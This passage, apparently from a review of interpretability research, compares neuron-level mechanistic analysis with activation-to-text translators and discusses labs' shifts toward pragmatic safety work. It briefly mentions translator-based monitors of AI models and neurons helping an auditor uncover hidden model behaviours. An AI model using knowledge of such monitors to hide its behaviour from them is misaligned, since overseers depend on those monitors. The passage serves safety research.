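Shone and Dunlap also look at what a neuron does to the output. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron seem to mix unrelated subjects, and its automatic description doesn't mention John, but it has a single effect on the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated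 concepts at once.

Their most relevant finding for chains is that neurons write in a roughly fixed basis, meaning that a neuron's output keeps about the same meaning across most layers. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If the encoding mostly stays the same, more of the change between two layers must be new content, and one translator could describe what many layers add. This would help explain why an NLA trained at layer 20 works on so many others. However, the finding doesn't cover what attention heads write, and there may be exceptions at the ends of the network, where reused NLAs also fail.

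Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. An accurate explanation of how a model recalls a fact may therefore consist of many small, interpretable contributions, none of them important enough to count as a step in a chain.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through the model, its loss (the error in its predictions) rose by only 2.9%. To find out what a neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or a clearly dominant one.

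AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions. Using a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a second result is more informative. When Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This tests the description's effect on the model's computation, which NLA training doesn't do.

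### Whether full mechanisms are worth pursuing

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete mechanisms. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is working well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it, but not well enough for those monitors to be the main line of defence.

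Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. The team would choose problems that suit its skills and measure its progress by experiment. On this view, a translation is worthwhile if it helps to catch or fix a problem, even if no one can describe the circuit behind it.

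Goodfire's researchers are more hopeful about mechanisms. Cammarata, who thinks the field misread its early evidence, argues that agents can now study neurons and circuits on a large scale. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one function and on whether weak activations are included, and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

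*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply that praises the work, notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished designs. A larger uncertainty is whether knowing what the neurons do is enough to explain an output. Goodfire's figures measure how well people and agents understand single neurons, while Anthropic had most difficulty combining parts to explain an output. Using raw neurons avoids the errors of a substitute model, and agents could do much of the work, but attention patterns would still need an explanation.

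The two approaches also depend on each other more than their disagreement suggests. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to interpret what neurons write, so their circuits rely on a translator. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also judge neurons by the pragmatists' standard. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

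A fair comparison of mechanisms and translations would use the same prompts for both, chosen before anyone looks inside the model. One team would write a chain of translations for each prompt, and another would build a circuit. Both would predict the results of the same interventions, and the researchers would record each team's hours and computing power.
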